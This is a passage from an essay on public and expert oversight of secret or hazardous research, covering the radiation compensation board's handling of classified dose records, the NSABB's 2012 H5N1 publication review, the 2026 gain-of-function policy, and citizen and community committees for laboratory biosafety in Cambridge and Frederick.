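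At the January 2006 meeting, Lewis Wade, the board's designated federal officer, reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had concluded it had no legal authority to add a class on the grounds that the evidence was classified. If the estimate was accurate enough, the petition failed. HHS relied on a verbal opinion from the Department of Justice that due process did not entitle claimants or the public to see such evidence.

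Michael Gibson, a board member, asked why the government's lawyers would not put this opinion in writing. Wade did not know but offered to ask again. Melius argued that the position disenfranchised the board, because members could not evaluate NIOSH work that depended on secret records. Liz Homoki-Titus, an HHS lawyer, replied that the position limited only the public's access, since members could obtain Q clearances.

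Her answer depended on the board having enough cleared members who could vote. Under the board's rules, members with a conflict of interest at a site could join the discussion of its dose methods but could not propose or vote on motions. Three members had full or partial conflicts at Y-12 alone. Members who got their clearances at a weapons site could therefore be disqualified from voting on the records they knew best. The board concluded that it needed many more clearances, and its chair, Paul Ziemer, asked Gibson and Melius to draft a letter requesting them.

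At the same meeting, the board found a temporary solution for the Pacific Proving Grounds, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons. NIOSH was going to discuss radiation data with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which might hold information that was not public. Gibson proposed that a cleared board member attend, and the board agreed without opposition. That member would act as a delegate for the others, but the board could choose who went and knew what question it wanted answered.

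In its studies of disease among workers, by contrast, NIOSH had a policy of not using classified information, according to a document on one such study, which the human rights group ICAAD has published. NIOSH reasoned that open research protected scientific integrity and public credibility. Researchers can leave out a secret record and acknowledge that their results are less certain, but leaving one out in the compensation program could change who gets paid.

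If NIOSH could not use classified records for dose estimates, some estimates would become impossible and more classes would qualify. That would help workers with the 22 listed cancers. Workers with other cancers could be worse off, because they would still need an estimate and the classified records might be the only support for their claims.

### How often the board disagreed with NIOSH

By February 26, 2006, eight petitions had gone through the full process, according to Miller. HHS had approved six classes at four sites and denied the other two petitions. The approved classes covered about 1,125 claims for the listed cancers. This three-quarters approval rate excludes nearly 20 petitions that HHS had disqualified at the earliest stage.

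The approvals do not show how independent the board was, because NIOSH itself sometimes recommended adding a class. The table compares NIOSH's position with the board's response in six cases.

| Workers | NIOSH's position | Board's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 uranium enrichment, 1943–1947 | Could not estimate doses | Agreed | Class added |
| Iowa Line 1, 1949–1974 | Could not estimate doses | Agreed, 11 to 0 | Class added |
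| Iowa radiographers, 1948–1949 | Proposed a class | Agreed | Class added |
| Mallinckrodt uranium plant, 1949–1957 | Could estimate doses | Demanded proof | Class added |
| Superior Steel | Could estimate doses | Agreed | Board voted against a class |
| Pinellas Plant, 1957–1990 | Could estimate doses | Had SC&A review the finding | Before the board in August 2026 |

The board clearly broke with NIOSH in only one of the six cases, Mallinckrodt. Six cases over two decades are too few to estimate how often the board disagreed with NIOSH, but Mallinckrodt shows what the board could do when it doubted the agency.

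The Mallinckrodt plant in St. Louis processed uranium. In July 2005 NIOSH told the board that it had enough data to estimate doses there from 1949 to 1957, and that it could complete 107 cases in about four months. Arjun Makhijani of SC&A disagreed, citing weak data on workers who moved around the plant, on radiation in the general environment and on infrequent accidents.

Former workers spoke about the accidents. Anthony Windisch, an electrician, said he had witnessed or experienced mishaps at almost every step of making uranium metal, including explosions that damaged the furnaces he repaired. Robert Leach, who cleaned furnaces, described molten metal running into the work area. Their accounts gave members reason to ask how NIOSH would estimate doses from events that nobody had measured.

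The plant had also never measured workers' exposure to three highly radiotoxic substances, and SC&A showed that these accounted for most of the risk to certain organs. NIOSH said that it could, in theory, still estimate the doses. The board obtained four reports from SC&A, held three meetings devoted to the case and demanded that NIOSH demonstrate its method. HHS eventually added the class.

This dispute took place largely in public. Denise Brock, who had filed the petition, could quote SC&A's findings to the board, and workers could correct a description of their plant. The board had little need for clearances, because its power came from its contractor and its willingness to keep asking questions.

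The Pinellas case has taken much longer. The plant, in Florida, handled metal tritides, compounds of a metal with radioactive hydrogen that make doses hard to estimate. According to the *Pinellas ABRWH Transcript Digest* (2026) from EECAP, a group that helps claimants, NIOSH concluded in December 2021 that it could reconstruct the doses, and the board assigned SC&A to review that finding in 2022. Almost five years after NIOSH's decision, the petitioners were still making their case. An independent review can correct an agency's mistake, but elderly workers may die before it is finished.

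### Reasons that members cannot give

Critics can object that giving board members clearances still leaves petitioners unable to respond to the secret evidence. Petitioners who once had to trust DOE must now trust board members who may be more sympathetic but have read the same files and cannot discuss them.

The objection is weak in the Iowa case. The board agreed with the petitioners and could explain most of its decision with public facts about the lack of monitoring. The only step hidden from the public was the check that weapon designs could not make up for the missing monitoring. A taxpayer might want to verify that step, but no worker lost a claim because of it.

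If classified records instead convinced members that NIOSH could estimate the doses, petitioners would lose because of evidence they could not examine. They might know the actual working distance, or that crews had removed a shield, but they could not point out that a calculation assumed otherwise if the assumption was secret. The 2006 HHS position allows this kind of denial.

DOE's offer of replacement wording may help. For example, a report could describe a task and the range of distances involved without revealing the weapon's design. But a dose estimate depends on numbers, and sometimes DOE removes the one a petitioner needs to challenge. DOE's 2009 plan also warned that classification guidance changes, so a document it has cleared may not be releasable months or years later.

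The board's votes give the public some information. Miller said that the early board was split six to six between different perspectives, so neither side could win alone. If people with opposing instincts and their own technical reviewers read the same secret records and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is better evidence than a statement from DOE. That evidence is weaker when only one or two members have read the records, or when the cleared members all come from one side. The board could make its votes more informative by disclosing how many members had read the classified evidence and whether any of them disagreed. It could usually do this without revealing a secret.

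Petitioners would still be at a disadvantage. In August 2026 Denise DeGarmo, who represents the Pinellas petitioners, presented to the board on whether NIOSH could reconstruct the doses accurately. EECAP (2026) published her materials with a statement that she "categorically denies" having received or distributed classified information. She had worked from archives, published government records and documents released under freedom-of-information law. She has to make her case without knowing what is in the records she could not use, which the board's members and contractor have a legal way to see.

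## The US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. Unlike the radiation board, which has seats for people who did the work that made others sick, the NSABB reserves no seat for a worker or a neighbor, although a mistake in its field could start a pandemic. Its best-known case began in 2011, when scientists wanted to publish two papers on how H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, might become able to spread between mammals. The board read the papers in private and advised against publishing them in full. Four months later, it met in closed session and reversed its advice.

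### A board of professionals

The board grew out of the anthrax letters of October 2001. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in Nature in May 2012, reports that Congress asked the National Academies how the country should handle dual-use research, and that a panel led by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a national advisory board in 2004. Scientists were anxious to show that they could police their own work. In 2003, Parney Albright of the Department of Homeland Security had warned them to devise a process before the public demanded that the government do it. The first 23 members were sworn in in June 2005.

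Under the board's 2024 charter, published by NIH, the Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints up to 25 voting members. At least eight federal departments and offices, including Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, also send nonvoting representatives. "Public perspective" is an optional field of expertise, so the Secretary does not have to appoint anyone from that field.

It is uncertain whether anyone has ever filled the board's public-perspective role. The roster published with the charter has shrunk to five voting members: a university research executive, a safety manager at a biotechnology company, a biomedical engineer, a hospital system's specialist in dangerous pathogens and a retired immunologist. It lists their professional posts and does not link any of them to the public perspective. Scientific American describes the 2012 members as having backgrounds in fields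 from biology and medicine to national security and law, which also suggests a board of professionals. But neither description shows which field the Secretary meant each member to represent, and an earlier Secretary may have chosen someone for the public role.

The health department has a firmer rule for another of its boards, the National Biodefense Science Board. One of the board's 13 voting members must come from an organization that represents health care consumers, according to *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*, from the department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR). That member may not be a layperson, since a consumer group could send a professional advocate, but the department can't drop the seat in favor of another microbiologist.

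The biosecurity board also has little control over what information it sees. Its charter has no equivalent of the radiation board's right to any information that board considers relevant. An NIH employee calls the meetings and approves the agendas, and the Secretary decides whether to close a meeting. The biosecurity board therefore depends on NIH, which funds much of the research the board might want to question.

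### From the manuscripts to the first advice

In 2006 NIH convened a panel to set priorities for avian influenza research, and the panel called for experiments on how the virus might come to spread from person to person. NIH then funded several projects, including those of Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, told Nature that it had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

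The bird flu work became public in September 2011, when Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta. He had submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka had submitted his to Nature. Reviewing individual papers was not officially part of the board's job, but NIH had occasionally asked it to. In 2005 the board had supported full publication of two papers on the 1918 influenza virus. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who was acting chair during the H5N1 review, later said he wished the board had taken more time over them.

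On October 12, 2011, eight of the board's members began receiving packages containing the two manuscripts, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy them after the review. The other voting members, 22 in all, soon joined the discussion, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

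On November 21 the board recommended redaction. The journals would publish the conclusions, including that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but only approved scientists and health officials would receive the methods and data, to keep the details from hostile readers. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first very uncomfortable with redaction, which he thought was a slippery slope. He changed his mind when the data and expert analysis persuaded him that the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that nobody could take the information back after publication.

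The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in late December that it would follow this advice. But it could only ask the journals to withhold the details, and someone would have had to build a system for sharing them with approved readers. Keim said that everyone hated the plan, including the researchers and the people who would not get the data, and that the government "couldn't figure out how to do it".

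In mid-February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held its own closed meeting in Geneva. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented data that were not public and clarified how dangerous their viruses were. The participants, mostly academic influenza researchers, recommended full publication of both papers. They knew the subject well, but many worked in a field that stood to lose if governments began to restrict its results. The researchers then revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked the board to reconsider.

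### The closed session of March 2012

The board met at NIH on March 29 and 30, with about 60 administrators, officials and non-voting members observing. Everyone had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence. The researchers then gave presentations, and board members reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours.

According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board's report on the meeting, members had to assess how someone might misuse the two papers, weigh the risks and benefits of releasing them, and recommend how much to release. Besides the manuscripts, they received new, non-public epidemiological information and a classified security briefing. They also heard from public health officials, influenza experts, journal editors and security experts.

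The board supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or unless the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it.

On Kawaoka's paper, the board voted unanimously for full publication. On Fouchier's paper, it voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. It added that certain further information, which would make misuse easier, should stay out of the paper. The two sides gave different answers to the main questions about Fouchier's work:

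| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the paper soon? | Not as written | Yes, immediately and directly |
| Would the details help public health? | They might improve surveillance, risk assessment and vaccine planning | They might not be relevant to viruses in nature, and could distract from more important changes there |
| How soon would any benefit come? | The details were directly applicable to current and future surveillance | Probably not in the near term, because surveillance was too weak to use them fully |
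| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the details could damage it | It was essential, but the benefits would still take time |

The majority also noted that both laboratories had worked under rigorous safety conditions. Those conditions were relevant to whether the virus might escape but had little bearing on what a reader might do with the paper.

All 18 voters had read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefings, but they still disagreed about whether the Fouchier paper was dangerous, which looks like a technical question. According to Keim, even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about how uncertain the answer was.

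### How redaction dropped out

The board had preferred redaction in November, but by March it was no longer an option. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Redaction might also endanger an agreement on sharing influenza samples and information, which WHO members had reached in 2011 after years of debate. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, thought redaction sounded like a plan to keep useful findings from them.

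Members concluded that they could recommend only full publication or none. WHO's experts had already decided in February that nobody could create a system of limited access quickly, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota center that Osterholm directs. American and Dutch export rules were obstacles to such a system.

The board could not remove these obstacles in two days. But Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access, so the 12 to 6 vote does not show that two-thirds of the members thought full publication was the best policy. Members with that preference had to choose between two options they did not want, and if three members of the majority had chosen the other one, the vote would have been a tie.

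The board's report called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need to know, and both sides supported this. The board had also recommended in 2007 that the government develop ways to communicate sensitive research, including restricted publication. If officials had built such a system then, the board could have chosen it in 2012. The outcome therefore depended on the government's failure to prepare, whether or not officials pushed members toward publication.

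CIDRAP reported that the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the board, would make the final recommendation to the journals. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's later that year.

### Osterholm's complaint and the agency's denial

On April 12 Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government. In the letter, which was leaked, he said the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

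Osterholm complained that the speakers were mostly people who did this kind of influenza research and had an interest in the result. He said he had suggested disinterested scientists with relevant expertise, but NIH did not invite them. Speakers argued that the papers would help surveillance, but nobody who did frontline surveillance was there to confirm it. Osterholm, who had worked on biosecurity for the health department for 20 years, also called the security briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever attended.

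Patterson denied all of this. She wrote that there was "no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee", according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies*. She said her office had received no suggestions for speakers from Osterholm, and that many members had told her the briefing was "thorough and helpful". NIH at first refused to give journalists her letter, but released it after sharing it with Congress.

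Emails could show whether Osterholm suggested any speakers. Outsiders would find it harder to resolve the dispute over the briefing because its contents were classified. Osterholm believed that the briefing had influenced many members, but the board did not explain in its published findings what it added. The public had only one member's harsh judgment and an official's summary of what unnamed members had told her.

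Osterholm had lost the vote, but David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who also voted no, shared his concerns. Relman told Nature that the process felt unbalanced and that he had too little time to assess new data that no other scientists had reviewed. 660 CityNews did not report any member publicly defending the speakers list, though Patterson's letter defended it in general terms. Congressman Jim Sensenbrenner wrote to NIH and the White House to ask how officials had reached their decisions.

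The suspicion was hard to dispel because NIH had funded the research, managed the board, and funded some of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that he had thought about the danger of voting against his funder's interests, but said he had followed his conscience when he favored publishing both papers. Anthony Fauci, a non-voting board member who led the NIH institute that funded much pathogen research, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". He may well have been right. Imperiale's remark shows only that a member could worry about revenge without anyone threatening it.

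### What a lay member could have judged

A lay member could not have judged from the manuscripts how dangerous Fouchier's virus was or whether a reader could reproduce it, so virologists had to. The case also raised technical questions that virologists could not answer. People who ran surveillance programs had to judge whether health agencies could use the findings, and intelligence analysts had to judge whether any hostile group had the skill and motive to misuse them.

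After hearing from the experts, board members still had to decide what to do when the experts disagreed. Suppose that most virologists think a paper is safe to publish, but a third think it could help someone start a pandemic. Training in virology doesn't determine whether that risk is acceptable. A lay member could have asked why the board's test stressed near-term danger when publication was permanent, or how confident the majority needed to be before releasing information that couldn't be taken back.

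A lay member might also have asked why speakers were praising the papers' value for surveillance when nobody who did surveillance was in the room. Asking that takes no scientific training. The four citizens who watched the chemical weapons program's closed evaluation did something similar when they compared the evaluators' conduct with written criteria. The biosecurity board also had written criteria, in the frameworks it had developed for deciding whether to publish dual-use research.

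Secrecy was a weak reason for leaving out a single member of the public. One more reader would have added some risk of a leak, but about 60 onlookers were already in the room. The classified briefing would have required a clearance, which officials could have arranged in advance for a standing member.

There are better reasons to doubt that a lay seat would have changed much. Two respected scientists raised the questions about balance and time and were outvoted. A lay member with one vote out of 19 and two hours to read the revised manuscripts would have been in a weaker position. The radiation board's lay members had their own technical contractor to find weak points in NIOSH's methods, but the biosecurity board had no equivalent in this review. An American lay member also could not have spoken for poultry farmers in Indonesia, who had as much at stake as anyone.

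The board's members disagreed about the remedy. Osterholm wanted review on an "expert, scientific, risk-benefit basis" with disinterested experts from several fields, which would have addressed conflicts of interest without involving the public. Keim wanted a public process that drew on "different segments of our society", but he did not explain how a board could debate a sensitive manuscript in public.

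His proposal is easier to carry out before an experiment begins. When NIH's panel set its priorities in 2006, there were no results to withhold. Members of the public could have used a general description of such work to discuss whether the government should pay for it, and on what conditions. By October 2011 the government had paid for the research, the scientists had done it, and the journals had the papers. The board could advise only on publication, and Relman described this as discussing the issue at "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

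### From the bird flu papers to the 2026 policy

The government began moving its review to an earlier stage while the board was still meeting. On March 29, 2012, it issued a policy directing agencies to identify and monitor any dual-use research they funded. Keim pointed out that the policy did not require review by disinterested parties.

In October 2014, after further debate and a series of unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and two other kinds of virus. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and the dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The biosecurity board advised on a replacement for the pause, and in January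 2017 the White House recommended that departments review the riskiest proposals before funding them.

A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted in July that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The replacement arrived on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

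The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A project falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven listed outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". If a project only might produce such an outcome, the policy calls it potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency can fund it only after a national review. The review works as follows:

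1. The lead researcher decides whether the proposal might fall into either category and states the conclusion in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a review group at the institution analyze the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they also prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. A single national body reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
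4. The funding agency decides.

Under the policy, the national body is an "independent third-party review body". Each year it may also check up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers said the rules did not apply. In an emergency, or for research critical to national security, agency heads can request a faster review, which the body should complete within 30 days.

Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. Even some who wanted tighter rules feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, said the policy's broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks.

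The vagueness is also relevant to who should sit on the review body. Under the policy, people with relevant scientific expertise judge whether an outcome is likely enough to count, but deciding which consequences for society are "significant" is a different kind of judgment. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions, lost trade and harm to recreation such as hunting and fishing, and residents could help judge how bad those would be.

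### Membership and reporting of the national body

The policy gives residents no place on the body. The body must consist of "officials and subject matter experts" in 13 named fields, from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. It can add other fields, but a new member would still have to be an official or an expert. The list does not include "public perspective", which the older board's charter mentions. The policy encourages, but does not require, research institutions to include local people in their own review groups.

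Calling the body "independent" is generous, since the agencies that fund the research will set it up and officials may sit on it. The policy does require the body to publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Outsiders could then look up a member's grants and employers, which addresses part of what troubled people about the 2012 review. The disclosures would not show whether the members had heard from a balanced set of speakers.

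Intelligence, defense and law enforcement agencies must have a chance to share information with the body. As in 2012, classified evidence could therefore influence advice that the public sees only in summary.

Each year the body must report publicly on its recommendations. It has to avoid releasing information that might compromise any of the following:

- national security;
- the safety and security of research;
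- confidential business information;
- sensitive information about identifiable people;
- legitimate intellectual property.

The second item covers unclassified details that someone could misuse, which the open-meetings law does not name as a reason for closing a meeting. Protecting such details is sensible, but the "might compromise" standard is easy to meet, and the policy does not require the body to state how much it has left out or why. A report could give the number of projects reviewed and the number recommended but omit everything that would let a reader judge the reasoning.

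The public report also covers only the body's recommendations. The agencies send annual reports on the projects reviewed to the White House science office, the national security adviser and the budget office, but the policy does not require agencies to publish them. An outsider might therefore learn that the body advised against a project but not whether the agency funded it anyway.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act could fill some of these gaps, but only if the body includes someone from outside the government. The policy says only that the body will write a charter and procedures consistent with applicable law.

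Federal agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the body. By early December they had not publicly announced it or published a list of members. They may have set it up quietly, but its members must be named, so its existence should become public. Federal funding for this research remains suspended until the review system exists and agencies have issued their guidance. Delay therefore keeps risky work from starting, but it also holds up projects that the body might find acceptable.

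Some members of Congress want a board with the power to make decisions, which neither the biosecurity board nor the new body has. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Senator Rand Paul reported to the Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by statute. The Government Accountability Office describes the proposed board as an independent body that would both review high-risk research and approve federal funding for it.

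### What the health department does not publish

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined how HHS reviews risky pathogen research before the new policy appeared. Its report, *High Risk Research* (January 20, 2026), found that the department had procedures for assessing risks and safeguards but did not share some key information about them with the public.

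The HHS website described the four projects that NIH had sent for the department's special review of enhanced pandemic pathogens since 2018. Researchers had changed three to make them acceptable, and HHS had not funded the fourth. The department told other officials more than it told the public about the much larger group of projects under the older dual-use rules. In December 2024, for example, its agencies sent the White House a report on the risks reviewers had identified in these projects and the measures taken to reduce them.

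Even the number of projects was not routinely public. NIH officials told GAO that the agency had supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by those rules. Work on a listed pathogen can be routine, so the figure is not a count of dangerous experiments. But without it, outsiders could not tell whether the four projects in the special review were most of the risky work or a small fraction of it.

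The officials' explanations had little to do with security. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish the information because nothing required them to. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the department's preparedness office supported releasing general information, such as the number of proposals reviewed and the number turned down because of risk. The CDC officials added that agencies should consider security and private or proprietary information when deciding what to release. Totals like these would rarely reveal sensitive information of either kind.

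GAO recommended that HHS publish and regularly update the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risks, and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that dangerous gain-of-function research was suspended and that it would ensure transparency once a new policy was in place.

In 2023, GAO asked HHS to disclose the makeup and expertise of the groups that reviewed enhanced pandemic pathogens, and how they applied their criteria. HHS had not done so by December 2025. The new policy would meet the first part of that request for the national body, which must name its members. It does not require the body to explain how it applies its criteria to a particular project.

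## Community members on laboratory review committees

The national bodies that review dangerous biological research consist of officials and experts. The people most exposed to an accident live near the laboratory, and they have had a larger role in local review. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents what conditions Harvard and MIT should meet before carrying out recombinant DNA research, which was disputed at the time.

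### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The dispute was about recombinant DNA, a technique in which scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell. On June 23, 1976, residents filled City Hall for a hearing at which Harvard and MIT professors testified, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted a ban. The following month the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, which it later extended by three months. The moratorium covered only the experiments that NIH considered more dangerous, which required P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest of four physical containment levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* explained at the time.

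Scientists agreed to pause their work while the city considered the matter. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write local rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that citizens took the pause as an admission of guilt.

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Some people wanted him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research along with a few neutral citizens, but Sullivan (1976) rejected the idea because he thought it would create antagonistic positions on the board. None of the members was a research scientist, though several worked in public health. Science for the People reported nine appointments, while Cambridge Day counts seven residents.

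Members therefore had no side to defend. They had a great deal to learn, and met twice a week for four months. Scientists on both sides had already argued their case at two public hearings and given the city written material. The board also drew on reports by other groups that had studied the research. NIH had published its safety guidelines, and experts disagreed about the danger in public, so the dispute did not depend on secret records. Members had to decide what to do when qualified people interpreted the same evidence differently.

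In December 1976 the board recommended that the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions set by the city. The Cambridge City Council passed an ordinance in February 1977 that included one such condition, that each institution prepare a manual of all its procedures for the work. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them (*DNA Eventually*). Wald said that it had educated itself well and had "exercised sober judgement".

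The council unanimously adopted all eight of the board's recommendations. Even Mayor Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. This is good evidence that the board influenced the council, which had split 5 to 4 over the moratorium. The board's effect on laboratory safety is less certain, because it took its extra conditions from other groups' reports and NIH already expected the researchers it funded to follow the guidelines.

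Cambridge kept using citizens for this work. In December 1977, three former members of the original board advised a new citizens' group, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, on how to monitor the research (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). Three years later, the council revived that board to study commercial manufacturing that used the technique (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). This subject may have been harder for a board that relied on open evidence, because companies protect their processes from competitors.

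### Biosafety committees and their outside members

The NIH guidelines of 1976 also created the institutional biosafety committee, a permanent local body that a research institution appoints to review its own experiments. The rule, quoted in the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Committee Membership*, requires at least five members who together can assess the safety of the research. At least two of them must have no other affiliation with the institution. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) puts the number of committees in the thousands, so community seats are far more common on these committees than on the cleanup boards.

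The outside members are meant to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Under the rule, they must be independent of the institution but need not be laypeople, so a microbiologist from a nearby university could fill one of the seats.

Committee members review how dangerous an organism is, where the new genetic material comes from, what the researchers plan to do with it and whether the staff have the right training. They then decide what containment the work needs. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* do not provide for giving outside members less information than other members. Staff may email the project documents to members in advance, but the committee must vote in a meeting, which may be held by video, and keep minutes.

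NIH recommends, but does not require, that at least one outside member attend every meeting. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, does require it, so its committee can't do business without an outside member present. At an institution without such a rule, the committee could approve an experiment with both outside members absent.

### What the public can read in the minutes

For decades, members of the public had to request a committee's minutes. Since June 1, 2025, institutions have had to post the approved minutes of new meetings on a public website and keep them there for at least five years. NIH also publishes the committees' rosters, with each member's name and role.

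Institutions may cut private or proprietary information from the minutes before posting them. NIH gives these examples:

- trade secrets and other confidential commercial information;
- members' home addresses and telephone numbers;
- specific details whose release would directly compromise institutional or national security.

An institution may not remove anything that is widely available elsewhere, which generally includes the names of members and lead researchers, the organisms used and grant numbers. NIH adds that most institutions should be able to document a safety review without putting sensitive details in the minutes.

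Colorado State University's *Policy on redacting IBC meeting minutes and/or protocols before release* (2008, revised 2018) gives researchers the first chance to remove proprietary information when someone requests their project documents. The university's lawyers then review the redactions and make the final decision. Their review matters because researchers, who know best which details a rival could use, also have a reason to remove anything embarrassing.

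The posting rule has already changed what at least one committee writes down. In August 2025, after discussing what NIH expected, the committee at the San Diego Biomedical Research Institute decided that future minutes would include a summary of each project, its risk assessment, the staff's training and the committee's discussion (SDBRI 2025). At the same meeting, it approved the minutes of its meeting the previous December. Institutions don't have to post minutes until they are approved, so if a committee seldom meets, the public can wait eight months to learn what it decided.

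Other minutes contain very little. Nova Southeastern University (2025) posted minutes of a June meeting attended by six voting members, including an outside member who was not a scientist. The committee voted 5 to 0 to renew a project on the toxicity of an inhaled treatment. Under "Discussion", the minutes record only that one member had not yet arrived to vote. The decision may have been routine, since it was an annual renewal, but a neighbor could not learn from this entry why the committee considered the work safe.

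In August 2026, NIH proposed tightening these rules with a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and extend committee review beyond genetic research to other work with biohazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) keeps the two outside members and states that they must have votes. Institutions would also have to post reports of laboratory incidents and write their minutes on a standard form, which NIH (2026) has issued in draft. The comment period ended on October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

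### The Frederick committee and Fort Detrick

The city of Frederick, Maryland, has tried to oversee laboratories from the outside. Fort Detrick, an Army base in the city, houses the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), which studies pathogens such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. When the Army planned to expand the institute, a National Research Council committee found widespread, though not universal, concern among residents. Its report, *Communications and Cooperation with the Public* (National Academies, 2010), advised USAMRIID to do more to involve them.

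The committee recommended a community advisory board that would meet regularly. The board would have no decision-making power, but USAMRIID would have to respond to every suggestion and report regularly on problems as well as successes. The committee also wanted the institute to invite one of the board's nongovernmental members and someone from local government to join its biosafety committee, which reviewed experiments.

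City and county leaders set up the Containment Laboratory Community Advisory Committee later that year. It went further than the recommendation in one way, by covering every containment laboratory in the county. USAMRIID supplied a draft charter. Its commander, Colonel John Skvorak, said at a meeting that the committee "would have no direct control over the laboratories", according to The Frederick News-Post's *County, city to establish lab advisory board* (2010). Beth Willis, a resident, said at the same meeting that she wanted the committee to find solutions to residents' concerns and not just relay the laboratories' messages.

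Elected officials from the city and county appoint the containment laboratory committee's seven voting members, according to the State of Maryland's *Mission Statement* for the committee. At first the committee also had two alternates and two nonvoting liaisons from local government (Eckstein, *Containment laboratory committee weighs public opinion*, 2011). The laboratories did not choose the members, an advantage the citizens who watched the Army's chemical weapons evaluation did not have.

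The members had more technical expertise than most laypeople, however. Four of the six members who signed the Containment Laboratory Community Advisory Committee's *Testimony on House Bill 580* (2020) had doctorates. One seat is for the private life sciences industry and another for the private health sector. Such members could understand a technical report on a leak if they were able to obtain it.

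The committee did receive information in its early years. USAMRIID published data on its safety incidents in 2010 and 2011 and promised yearly updates. By 2012 the committee was holding monthly televised meetings, and its web page listed statements from the laboratories and a presentation by the CDC, which regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens (City of Frederick's *Containment Lab Community Advisory Committee* (2012)). In WTOP's *Local research lab watchdog group marks one year* (2011), Willis, by then the chair, welcomed the conversation as the first of its kind but said that "a whole lot more needs to go on".

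### The 2018 leak and the 2019 suspension

In May 2018, a tank at Fort Detrick's aging sterilization plant sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of laboratory wastewater that had not been heat-treated. The wastewater landed near an open storm drain that empties into a creek running through downtown Frederick. In *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?*, the journalist Alison Young reconstructed the spill from public records and the base's answers to her questions.

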